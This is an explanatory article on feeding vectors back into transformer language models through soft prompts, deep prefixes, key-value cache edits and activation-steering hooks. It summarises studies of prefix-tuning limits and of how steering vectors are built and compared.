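# Feeding internal state back into a language model with learned prefixes and activation steering

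## What does it mean to feed an internal state back into a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A small program then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. The input and output are ordinarily just text, but inside the network everything is computed with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can copy those vectors out, change them or put new ones in. Injection means putting a vector into the computation directly, rather than by giving the model text.

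Some researchers inject vectors to change a model's tone, or how readily it refuses requests, without retraining it. Others add a vector and watch the output to learn what that vector represents inside the network. A few inject vectors to give the model back something it has already computed and would otherwise discard. Strictly speaking, only this last use is feedback, although the others often go by similar names.

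### From tokens to a prediction

The models in question are nearly all decoder-only transformers. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, sets out the whole computation using GPT-2-small, an early and small example. Its vocabulary holds 50,257 tokens, and a table gives each token an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The model looks up the embedding of each input token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. (Many newer models mark position inside the attention step instead.)

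The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2-small has twelve layers, and each adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the stream at any layer as the input embedding plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added up to that point. The vector at one layer for one token position is called an activation. Because layers pass on information by adding vectors to the stream, a vector added from outside the model takes the same form as a layer's own contribution.

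Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. At each layer, three learned matrices turn the activation at a position into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. A mask sets the weight on later positions to zero. The output is the weighted average of the values. A position's key therefore affects how much weight it receives, and its value determines what it contributes to the average. Each layer of GPT-2-small runs twelve of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each.

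Before each attention block and each MLP, the model also normalises the activation. Pakniyat shows that this step, leaving aside its learned scaling and offset, moves every vector onto a sphere of fixed radius, so doubling an activation changes nothing downstream of the normalisation. Adding a vector of length 10 therefore barely changes the direction of an activation of length 200, but can change the direction of one of length 20 considerably. Steering strength, the number that multiplies an injected steering vector, is hard to interpret without knowing how long the activations are at that layer. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, rescales the vector to the average length of an activation at the chosen layer, so a strength of 0.07 adds a vector 7% as long as a typical activation.

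After the last layer, the model normalises that layer's output once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

### What survives one step of generation

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an example of a single step with a three-word vocabulary. The prompt is "The dog chased", and the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The sampling program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, most likely "cat", and appends it to the prompt. If it draws "cat", the next step begins with the embedding of "cat".

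To process "cat", attention needs the keys and values of "The", "dog" and "chased". The software has stored these in the key-value cache, so the model does not compute them again. The stored keys and values stay correct because the mask prevents later tokens from changing the activations of earlier ones. Pakniyat proves that the cache and the new token together give exactly the same next logits as a full recomputation. GPT-2-small caches 18,432 numbers per token (768 for keys and 768 for values in each of twelve layers). Krishnamurthy describes generation in terms of control theory, with the cache as the state of the system and the sampled token as the action that moves it to the next state.

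Only the chosen token and the cached keys and values carry over to the next step. The software discards the queries, the attention weights, the activations between layers and the logits, along with the 0.242 probability that "ball" received. If "cat" had been chosen with a probability of 0.99, the next step would have started from the same embedding.

The model does keep part of its internal state, though, in the key-value cache. Keys and values are projections of the activations entering each layer, so the cache holds a partial, transformed copy of that state. It contains nothing from the output of the last layer, and the final probability distribution affects the next step only through the one token drawn from it. The model can still recompute that distribution, since the text that produced it remains in the context, but it does not receive the distribution as an input.

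*Compiler-First State Space Duality and Portable O(1) Autoregressive Caching for Inference* (2026) describes state-space models as carrying a fixed-size hidden state that summarises all the preceding text, whereas a transformer's cache grows with every token.

### Three places where a vector can enter

The earliest entry point is the input embedding. The first layer accepts any vector of the right length, even one that isn't the embedding of a token. A soft prompt, a set of trained vectors placed before the input, enters here. *Stream of Belief* (2026) also uses this entry point, replacing the embedding of the sampled token with the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. In the toy example, the next input would be 0.659 times the embedding of "cat", plus 0.242 times that of "ball", plus 0.099 times that of "car". *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*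 (2025) describes a compromise in which the sampled token still appears in the text but a mixed embedding goes back into the model.

A vector can also enter the model as a key or a value. A deep prefix supplies separate trained vectors at every attention layer, and later tokens attend to them as if earlier tokens had produced them. One can also edit the cache entries of real tokens. The procedure in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) runs the prompt through the model normally, changes the cached keys and values at one token position in each layer, and then generates text without further intervention. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) describes a variant that changes only the values, which alters what a position contributes but not the key used to compute its attention weight.

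The remaining entry point is the residual stream. The usual tool is a hook, a function that runs when a chosen layer is computed and can read or change its output. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish passive programming, which records internal states and leaves generation intact, from active programming, which alters those states. In steering, the hook replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α the strength, and the layers above process the result like any other activation. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical set-up, in which hooks on three layers add αv at every generation step.

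These entry points overlap. Jones adds a vector after a middle layer of a small model, at every position including those of the prompt, and points out that this also affects the keys and values of later layers. Steering the residual stream therefore changes the cache indirectly, and a vector put in at the embedding is the residual stream's starting value. A more reliable distinction is whether the injection adds positions to the sequence, which Zhu and Zhu (2026) call prompting in *One Token Can Be Enough*, or changes existing ones, which they call steering. Learned prefixes are a form of prompting in this sense.

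### Where the vector comes from

The entry point says nothing about the vector's origin, and much of the confusion over "internal state" starts there.

One way to get a vector is to train it. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the vector until the model produces the output the experimenter wants. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes a case from 2019, before transformers dominated this work, in which researchers searched for a vector that would make a frozen recurrent language model produce a given sentence word for word. Soft prompts and deep prefixes are found by the same kind of search.

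Averaging takes less compute. In the difference-of-means method, the experimenter runs the model on two contrasting sets of examples, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one set's average from the other's. Jones built a "philosophy" direction this way from eight philosophical sentences and eight neutral ones on topics such as meetings and packages, using the activation at the last token of each sentence.

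A vector can also come from the model's own run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers record the model's activations while it writes out its reasoning on a question. They then patch one of those activations into another run in which the model must answer directly.

Finally, a program outside the model can supply the vector, or its strength, from variables that the program keeps between steps. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, Subaharan (2026) gives a conversational agent three numbers for its emotional state (valence, arousal and dominance) and updates them after each turn with a rule that includes momentum. Subaharan states that these numbers are not part of the model's activations. They return to the model as a written instruction in the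 prompt, so the system feeds back a state without injecting a vector. A similar controller could set a steering strength instead.

"Internal state" is literally accurate only for captured activations, and it only loosely describes the trained or averaged vectors that much of the literature injects. A trained prefix need not resemble any activation that text would produce. A difference of means is computed from activations, but they come from other texts and were averaged before the current run, so it contains nothing about what the model is computing now. An outside controller's state is internal to the controller rather than the model. The probability-weighted embedding in *Stream of Belief* comes close because it depends on the current run, but it is the model's output converted into an input embedding, not a copied internal activation.

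### Open and closed loops

Jones notes that ordinary generation is already a loop, because each chosen token is fed back into the model. The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" refer only to how the injection is set. In an open loop, someone fixes the vector and its strength in advance, while in a closed loop, both are adjusted in response to a reading taken inside the model as it runs.

Uncertainty is a convenient example. A standard measure is the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. *ARES* (2025), which uses entropy as a training signal, stresses that entropy is a property of the distribution, not of the token drawn from it. For "cat", "ball" and "car" above, the entropy is 0.85 using natural logarithms, and the maximum for three words is 1.10, when all are equally likely. Suppose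 an engineer also has a steering vector v that makes text more hesitant. Adding 0.05v at every step is an open loop, because the addition is the same whether the model's prediction was nearly certain or close to a tie. To close the loop, the engineer's program computes the entropy after each step and adds a tenth of it, times v, at the next. While the model processes "cat", its residual stream then includes an added 0.085v, which reflects uncertainty that the word itself does not convey. If the entropy had been 0.10, the program would have added 0.01v. The added vector changes the next distribution, which changes the next entropy value and therefore the next addition.

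Methods can also read quantities other than entropy. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes, single-layer classifiers that take an activation and return the probability that the model's answer is correct. The method in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) measures how closely an activation aligns with the output weights of the most likely token, treats close alignment as confidence, and uses that score to guide its steering. *U-Space* (2026) reads several categories of uncertainty from the activations token by token and steers along the same categories, but it does not close a loop, because the dose is a set fraction of the activation's length and does not depend on the reading.

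Many controllers compare the reading with a target and act on the difference, called the error, rather than returning the raw reading. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this to models that control robots. The target might be twice the initial height, and the steering coefficients change over time with the remaining error. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, make this comparison within a single pass through the network. At each layer, they take the dot product of the current activation with a unit-length direction, subtract the result from a target value, and scale the correction by the difference. A loop can run from layer to layer, from token to token or, as in Subaharan's agent, from one turn of a conversation to the next.

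Researchers sometimes disagree about which methods qualify. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) use the standard industrial controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated sum of past errors and the error's rate of change, and they call the design closed-loop. Skifstad and colleagues class it as effectively open-loop because the control signals are computed offline. On the definition above, Skifstad and colleagues are right, because the errors are average differences between two sets of example prompts and are fixed before the user's prompt arrives. A useful check on any such method is whether the injected vector would have been different if the model had been processing something else.

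## How does a learned prefix change what the model computes?

A learned prefix is an open-loop injection because its vectors are fixed after training and precede every input unchanged. Their effect still varies with the input, because attention is split between the prefix and the text in proportions that depend on the text.

### What training changes

Training a soft prompt is usually called prompt tuning. It uses example inputs paired with the desired outputs. The frozen model processes the soft prompt and an input, and assigns a probability p to each token of the desired output. The loss is the sum of −log p over those output tokens. Gradient descent lowers this loss by adjusting only the numbers in the soft prompt.

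A soft prompt's activations at each layer don't depend on the input that follows, because the attention mask hides later positions. Training a deep prefix sets the vectors at each layer directly, whereas the model computes a soft prompt's vectors from its embeddings. In GPT-2-small, each position has 768 trainable numbers in a soft prompt and 18,432 in a deep prefix.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the deep version. Adapting a model to a task then usually meant fine-tuning, which updates every weight and requires storing a full copy of the model for each task. Li and Liang instead trained prefixes for GPT-2 to turn data tables into sentences, and for BART, which has a separate encoder for its input, to summarise news articles. On a set of restaurant descriptions, a prefix of about 250,000 numbers, roughly 0.1% of the size of the GPT-2 model they used, scored 69.7 on BLEU,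 which measures word overlap with human-written references on a scale up to 100. Fine-tuning all the weights scored 68.2. On summarisation, a prefix of the same relative size scored 35.1 on ROUGE-L, a similar overlap measure, below the 37.3 for fine-tuning.

Li and Liang found that training only the embedding layer, which amounts to a soft prompt, lowered the best BLEU score on the restaurant data from 69.7 to 62.2. That score came from a prefix of 10 positions, and 20 positions scored 61.9, so a longer prefix did not make up for the missing layers. Deep prefixes, which are trained at every layer, worked best at about 10 positions for table-to-text generation and 200 for summarization. With longer prefixes, the training loss kept falling but results on new examples got slightly worse, a sign of overfitting.

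The prefix's initial values mattered most when there were few training examples. Random vectors gave poor results that varied a lot between runs. Li and Liang got better results by running real words through the model and using their activations as the initial prefix. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", worked slightly better than unrelated words such as "elephant", but both worked better than random vectors.

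They also found that adjusting the prefix directly made training unstable, so they trained a smaller matrix together with an MLP that expands it into the prefix, and discarded the MLP afterwards. In *Revisiting Prefix-Tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that this method also has a theoretical basis. The MLP generates the key and value of each prefix position from the same small vector, which ties together when a position draws attention and what it then contributes. They prove that, in a simplified statistical model, this sharing lets training recover a good prefix from far fewer examples. In their summarisation runs, ROUGE-L was 34.4 with the MLP and 29.9 without it.

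### The arithmetic of one attention head

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) derive a prefix's effect on a single attention head. Each position has a score, the exponential of its scaled query-key dot product, and its attention weight is that score divided by the sum of all the scores.

Suppose the scores of the ordinary text, the content, add up to C, and a prefix with one position has score P. The prefix then takes a share of the attention equal to

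a = P / (C + P).

A content position with score s used to have weight s/C. It now has s/(C + P), which equals (1 − a) × s/C. Every content weight shrinks by the same factor, so

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × prefix value.

Suppose two content tokens have scores 3 and 1 and values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the head's output is (0.75, 0.25). Adding a prefix with score 4 and value (0, 2) brings the total score to 8, so a is 0.5, and the output becomes half of (0.75, 0.25) plus half of (0, 2), or (0.375, 1.125). No weighted average of the two content values could have a second number above 1, so the prefix has added something that was not in the text. The content tokens now have weights of 0.375 and 0.125, which are still in the ratio 3 to 1, and no choice of prefix key or value would make this head attend more to the second token than to the first.

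The content affects how far the output moves, but not the point it moves towards. This resembles adding a steering vector at a strength that varies with the text, except that the old output also shrinks. If the content scores totalled 400 instead of 4, as they might in a long document, the same prefix would take 4/404 of the attention, so the strength would be only about 0.01 and the head's output would hardly change.

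A prefix with several positions can shift the output in different directions, depending on how attention is divided among them. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, this division was nearly the same for every input, so most of the possible variation went unused. They suggest this is because each prefix vector must both attract attention through its key and set the direction through its value, and these requirements conflict.

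Fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys and can therefore turn a 3 to 1 ratio into 1 to 3. In a model with more than one layer, a prefix can also change attention ratios, but only indirectly, by altering the first layer's outputs, from which the second layer computes its queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing else between them. Before exponentiation, the second layer's score for position i attending to position j becomes a sum of four terms: one that depends on the prefix alone, one that also depends on the content at i, one that also depends on the content at j, and the original score, scaled down. The term for j can increase attention to every position whose content points in some chosen direction, such as all the numerals in a text. None of the terms creates a new way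 of matching the content at i with the content at j, which a model would need to learn in order to match each verb with its own subject.

### Text prompts, soft prompts and deep prefixes

Petrov and colleagues rank deep prefixes as more expressive than soft prompts, and soft prompts as more expressive than text prompts. Any text prompt can be turned into an equivalent soft prompt by using the embeddings of its tokens, and any soft prompt into an equivalent deep prefix by using the activations the model would compute from it. Neither conversion always works in reverse, because most vectors are not the embedding of any token, and most sets of layer-by-layer vectors are not what the model would compute from any soft prompt.

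A prefix of learned vectors can produce many more outputs than a text prefix of the same length. If a model always picks the most likely token, a single starting token can lead to at most V continuations, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can produce any of the V^N possible sequences of N tokens. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and sequences of five, that is 100,000 outputs instead of ten. In LLaMA-7B, they found that prompting with each of the 32,000 tokens gave 24,426 distinct completions, while a partial search over one vector found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences.

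The constructed transformer does this by using the vector as a lookup table with one entry for each token of the answer. Training on text doesn't require models to learn such a procedure, so the construction is weak evidence of what prompt tuning can make them do.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves corresponding limits for text prompts. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers when given text prompts of reasonable length (polynomial in the length of the answers). By contrast, earlier theoretical work showed that soft prompts can make suitable transformers memorise any finite dataset. Finding the best text prompt is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Soft prompts can be trained by gradient descent, though this may not find the best one either. The paper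 also shows that when a text prompt is much longer than the task, the model will probably give the same answer to all questions that have the same length and last token. The formula for a single head suggests why, since the content's own contribution shrinks towards zero as a approaches 1.

### Skills a prefix can call up

To test whether the fixed attention ratios matter, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order. It sorted 91% of test sequences correctly. Fine-tuning all its weights for descending order gave 85%, while a one-position prefix trained on the same task scored 0% in all ten runs. When the original model begins its answer, its head puts the most weight on the smallest digits. Descending order requires the most weight on the largest digits, but the prefix can only reduce the weight on every digit by the same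 proportion, so it can't reverse their ranking.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained a second small model on an even mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A one-position prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel, and that the prefix's push selects which one the MLP passes on. The activations at the last input digit fit this account. They formed a separate cluster for each task when a prefix was present, but were unrelated to the model's answer when it was absent.

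Both models had one layer, where the single-head formula applies most directly. A more informative test used a 40-layer model and a 12-position prefix, which gave the prefix many chances to change attention patterns in later layers. After the model was trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could make it sort a sequence and then add one to each digit, a combination that was not in its training, with 93% accuracy. But a prefix trained to make it replace each digit with the number of times that digit occurs (so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1) reached only 1%. Counting was a new skill for the model, though not a hard one, since two layers with two heads are enough to do it exactly.

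In a four-layer version, Petrov and colleagues compared the prefix with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, and gave both exactly the same number of parameters. LoRA reached 92% on the counting task and the prefix reached 0%, so a shortage of trainable parameters does not explain the prefix's failure.

These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits extend to large ones. A model trained on much of the internet has so many skills for a prefix to select and combine that the model may rarely lack one that is needed. They later showed that transformers with certain weights can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function when given the right prefix. The limits therefore depend on the weights that pretraining produces.

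### Competition between prefix and input

Deep prefixes are now rare on large models, where LoRA and similar methods give better results. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reject the common explanation that prefixes do worse because they cannot change attention patterns. They trained a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and looked at the attention weights in the model's final layer. After they removed the prefix positions and rescaled the other weights to sum to one, the pattern differed markedly from the original model's.

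Petrov and colleagues had already derived that a prefix changes attention in later layers, so the two papers disagree less than the framing suggests. The new evidence is also thin, with only one example from each of two datasets. Wang and colleagues also compare activations at the 18th layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. Similarity to the original model was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 positions, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. They treat this drop in similarity as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns, but it could equally come from the prefix values themselves, which shift the activations even when the content ratios stay fixed.

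Their own diagnosis is that the prefix and the input compete for the same attention. A long prefix drowns out the input, while a long input drowns out the prefix. (The formula they print for the prefix's share has only prefix scores in the denominator, which would leave no attention for the input at all. The argument works once the content scores are included, as in the formula of Petrov and colleagues.)

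In the earlier example, the prefix would need a score of 400 instead of 4 to keep half of the attention when the content scores total 400. On the original two-token input, that same prefix would take 400/404 of the attention, or 99%, leaving almost none for the text. Training can reduce this conflict because the score also depends on the query, but the prefix's key is the same for short and long inputs.

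PrefixMemory-Tuning, proposed by Wang and colleagues, removes the learned part from this competition. It adds φ(q)ᵀM to the head's output without scaling that output down, where q is the current query, φ is a fixed function and M is a trained matrix. This is closer to adding a vector to the activations, one that depends partly on the query. It is no longer a prefix, because it adds no positions to the sequence.

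Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three classification tasks: identifying the emotion in a comment (GoEmotions), identifying the topic of an encyclopedia abstract (DBpedia) and answering questions about dates (BigBench). They trained each method on one example per class. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five trials.

| Model and task | Deep prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
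|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, BigBench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GoEmotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DBpedia | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, BigBench | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

On average, the new method beat the deep prefix by 29.4 points and LoRA by 8.1 points. Wang and colleagues also used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 50,000 critiques of worked solutions. The new method scored 62.5% on one set of problems, compared with 23.9% for LoRA, and 60.0% on another, compared with 47.5% for LoRA.

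The prefix results are very poor. Guessing among 28 emotion labels would score 3.6%, so the prefix on LLaMA2 had learned almost nothing. Part of the gap may come from the training settings, since Li and Liang had found prefix training very sensitive to the learning rate, and Wang and colleagues report one constant rate throughout. The new method's success doesn't establish that competition for attention caused the poor results either, because the method both moves the learned part outside that competition and replaces a set of prefix vectors with a freely trained matrix, which is more expressive. A direct test would keep one trained prefix and lengthen the input. The arithmetic of the trade-off is sound, but it is still unclear how much of the poor performance it accounts for.

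### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find similar limits by treating the model as a Bayesian predictor. A network trained to predict sequences from many different sources has to infer from the text so far which source produced it. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each source, updates those probabilities with every token, and uses them to weight the average of the sources' predictions. Genewein and colleagues argue that training pushes networks towards this behaviour. On this view, a prompt is evidence about the source, and a good prompt leads the model to assign high probability to the target task.

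A long enough text prompt can in principle make the ideal predictor almost certain of the target task, if the target is a single task that the training data covered. Prompting can fail when the task requires behaviour unlike anything in training, much as in the counting experiment. It can also fail when the target is a mixture of tasks, because evidence in the prompt usually narrows the range of likely tasks and cannot leave the predictor split between two separate ones.

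Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin flips. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) on sequences from coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The ideal predictor is Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

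A text prompt for this model is a sequence of earlier flips. After three tails, the model predicts heads with probability 1/5, but if the next flip is heads, the prediction jumps to 2/6. The best prediction for this coin stays at 0.2. Only a long sequence with the right proportion of heads would hold the model's prediction steady, but the prompts in the experiment had six positions. Genewein and colleagues tried every six-flip prompt, and none reached the best achievable performance. A soft prompt of six vectors reached it in both networks. The vectors evidently put the networks into a state of near certainty about the coin that six real flips could not produce.

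The second target was an even mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. An ideal predictor starts at a 0.5 probability of heads and moves quickly towards 0.2 or 0.8 as it sees more flips. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails also gives 0.5, but it makes the model predict as if the coin were fair, and neither coin in the mixture is. No six-position prefix of any kind reached the best performance on this mixture, and lengthening the soft prompts to 25 vectors did not help. Fine-tuning all the weights succeeded, as did LoRA on the transformer. The Bayesian argument covers only prompts made of real tokens, but soft prompts showed the same limit.

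A soft prompt may do more than select among tasks a model has already learned. Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. With these prompts, the transformer came close to the ideal predictor for random coins and did fairly well on the two-coin mixture, although its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The same procedure had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. Soft prompts can apparently exploit computations that a transformer's structure makes available before any training. This transformer had only one attention layer and an alphabet of two symbols, so it is unclear whether the effect matters in language models.

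### Combining behaviours with learned tokens

A user may want an answer that is in German, under 90 words and in title case. Training a separate soft prompt for every such combination would be impractical, because fifteen behaviours can be combined in thousands of ways. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues instead train one input vector for each behaviour and another that joins them (*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, 2026).

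To train a behaviour token, Radevski and colleagues run the same frozen model twice. One run receives the question with a written instruction such as "Answer in Spanish", and the other receives the question followed by the token. The loss measures how far the second run's next-token probabilities are from the first's, so minimising it trains the token to have the same effect as the instruction. Each token starts as the average of the embeddings of the words in its instruction. They then freeze the behaviour tokens and train an "and" token in the same way on pairs of behaviours. An extra term in the loss keeps the "and" token at right angles to the behaviour tokens so that it does not turn into one of them.

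These tokens follow the question, so they are suffixes to it. Vectors placed before the input produce the same activations whatever the input is, but a token after the question can attend to it, so from the second layer onwards the token's keys and values depend on the question. Petrov and colleagues note that their theoretical limits need not apply to such tokens.

Radevski and colleagues left four of their fifteen behaviours out when training the "and" token, then tested combinations that included them. On Qwen3-8B, answers to these pairs satisfied both behaviours 76.9% of the time with tokens and 71.8% with written instructions. For three behaviours, the figures were 59.5% and 54.0%, even though the "and" token had joined only two in training. Placing the three behaviour tokens side by side without the "and" token gave 33.2%, and joining them with the model's ordinary embedding of the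 word "and" gave 47.1%.

Learned tokens do not always outperform plain-text instructions. In a wider comparison of seven models, tokens did worse than instructions on held-out combinations of three behaviours for Llama3-8B, OLMo-7B and Gemma3-4B, but using both together beat instructions alone on all seven. Tokens are also more sensitive to the order of the behaviours. On Qwen3-8B, the average accuracy gap between the best and worst orders of three behaviours was 25.5 points for tokens and 18.1 for instructions.

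With four behaviours on the larger Qwen3-14B, the tokens were less accurate than instructions (53.5% against 64.4%), and their accuracy varied by 60 points depending on the order. Combining the two methods gave 67.5%. A program can check all of these behaviours, such as length, language and format, and a written instruction can describe them, so the results do not show whether learned tokens would combine equally well for tone or style.

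## How is a steering vector made and added through a hook?

Unlike a learned prefix, a steering vector v changes the activations of tokens already in the sequence. The vector must be found before it can be added at strength α.

### Vectors from contrasting examples

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, got usable vectors from just two short prompts. Their method runs the model on a prompt with the desired property, such as "Love", and on one with the opposite property, such as "Hate", after padding the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations at the chosen layer, the steering vector is

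v = h₊ − h₋.

Since a prompt can have several tokens, v is a short sequence of vectors, and the method adds each one to a matching position in the user's prompt. Without steering, a model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector changed the continuation to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

This method needs only two passes through the model, whereas earlier researchers ran gradient descent for each new steering vector. Its weakness is that v contains every difference between the two prompts. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in how common they are and in which words tend to follow them, and these differences can't be averaged out with a single pair.

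The difference of means uses many examples instead. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations on examples with and without the behaviour, then

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

where the division gives v a length of 1, so that α alone sets the size of the change. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used 256 pairs of completions for each concept and recorded the activation at the last prompt token.

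Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps those shared by the whole set. If the positive examples are consistently longer, v will partly represent length. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that some contamination is unavoidable even with perfect examples. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than d concepts must let some of them overlap. Adding the vector for one concept then adds a little of others, which can help or hinder depending on the input. The researchers offer this as the reason the same vector can work on one input and fail on another, and argue that nobody can tell from the vector which will happen.

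### Probes, dictionaries and gradient descent

A linear probe gives a direction as a by-product of classification. It estimates the probability that a text has some property as

p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. The steering vector is v = w/‖w‖, the direction in which the estimate rises fastest. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* describes probes of this kind for pairs of emotions, trained on activations averaged over all the tokens of a text. Adding the resulting directions shifted the emotional tone of generated text.

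A probe needs labelled examples, but they don't have to be matched pairs. It is trained only to separate the two classes, so it may rely on a feature that later layers don't use, and then it will classify well but steer badly. In practice the two kinds of vector can steer almost equally well. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards various emotions and had GPT-4o label its open-ended answers. The target emotion appeared in 74.6% of answers with difference of means and 74.5% with probe weights. The choice of activations mattered more, since a probe trained on the last token of each text instead of the average over all tokens reached only 61.5%.

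A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where most of the coefficients f are zero for any given activation. To steer, one picks the direction dᵢ that seems to represent the desired concept and sets v = dᵢ. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of directions, so finding the right one is a task in itself. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, point out that the desired concept may not be in the dictionary at all.

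Gradient descent can also train v directly, much as it trains a soft prompt. Given instructions x and desired responses y, it lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y, with h replaced by h + αv).

For each concept, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, Bao and colleagues used 72 instructions paired with responses that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept.

Earlier work trained only v, then searched for a good strength α by generating hundreds of responses for each vector. Bao and colleagues train α and v together. Only the product αv reaches the model, but how it is split between α and v affects training. One step changes the product by Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv, and one of these terms dominates if either α or v learns much faster than the other. They derive that the two learning rates should be inversely proportional. For activations with n numbers, the initial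 value and updates of α should scale with √n, and those of v's entries with 1/√n.

The comparison of the methods uses AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades each response on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score runs from 0 to 2.

| Source of the vector | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
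| Sparse-autoencoder feature | not reported | 0.546 |
| Gradient descent, strength fixed at 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Gradient descent, strength chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Gradient descent, strength trained with the vector | 0.736 | 0.821 |

Trained vectors score more than twice as high as difference-of-means vectors, but only with a suitable strength. Some of that lead may come from the set-up, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training responses and graded the results. Trained vectors are also very sensitive to learning rates and starting values, which need tuning once for each model and layer.

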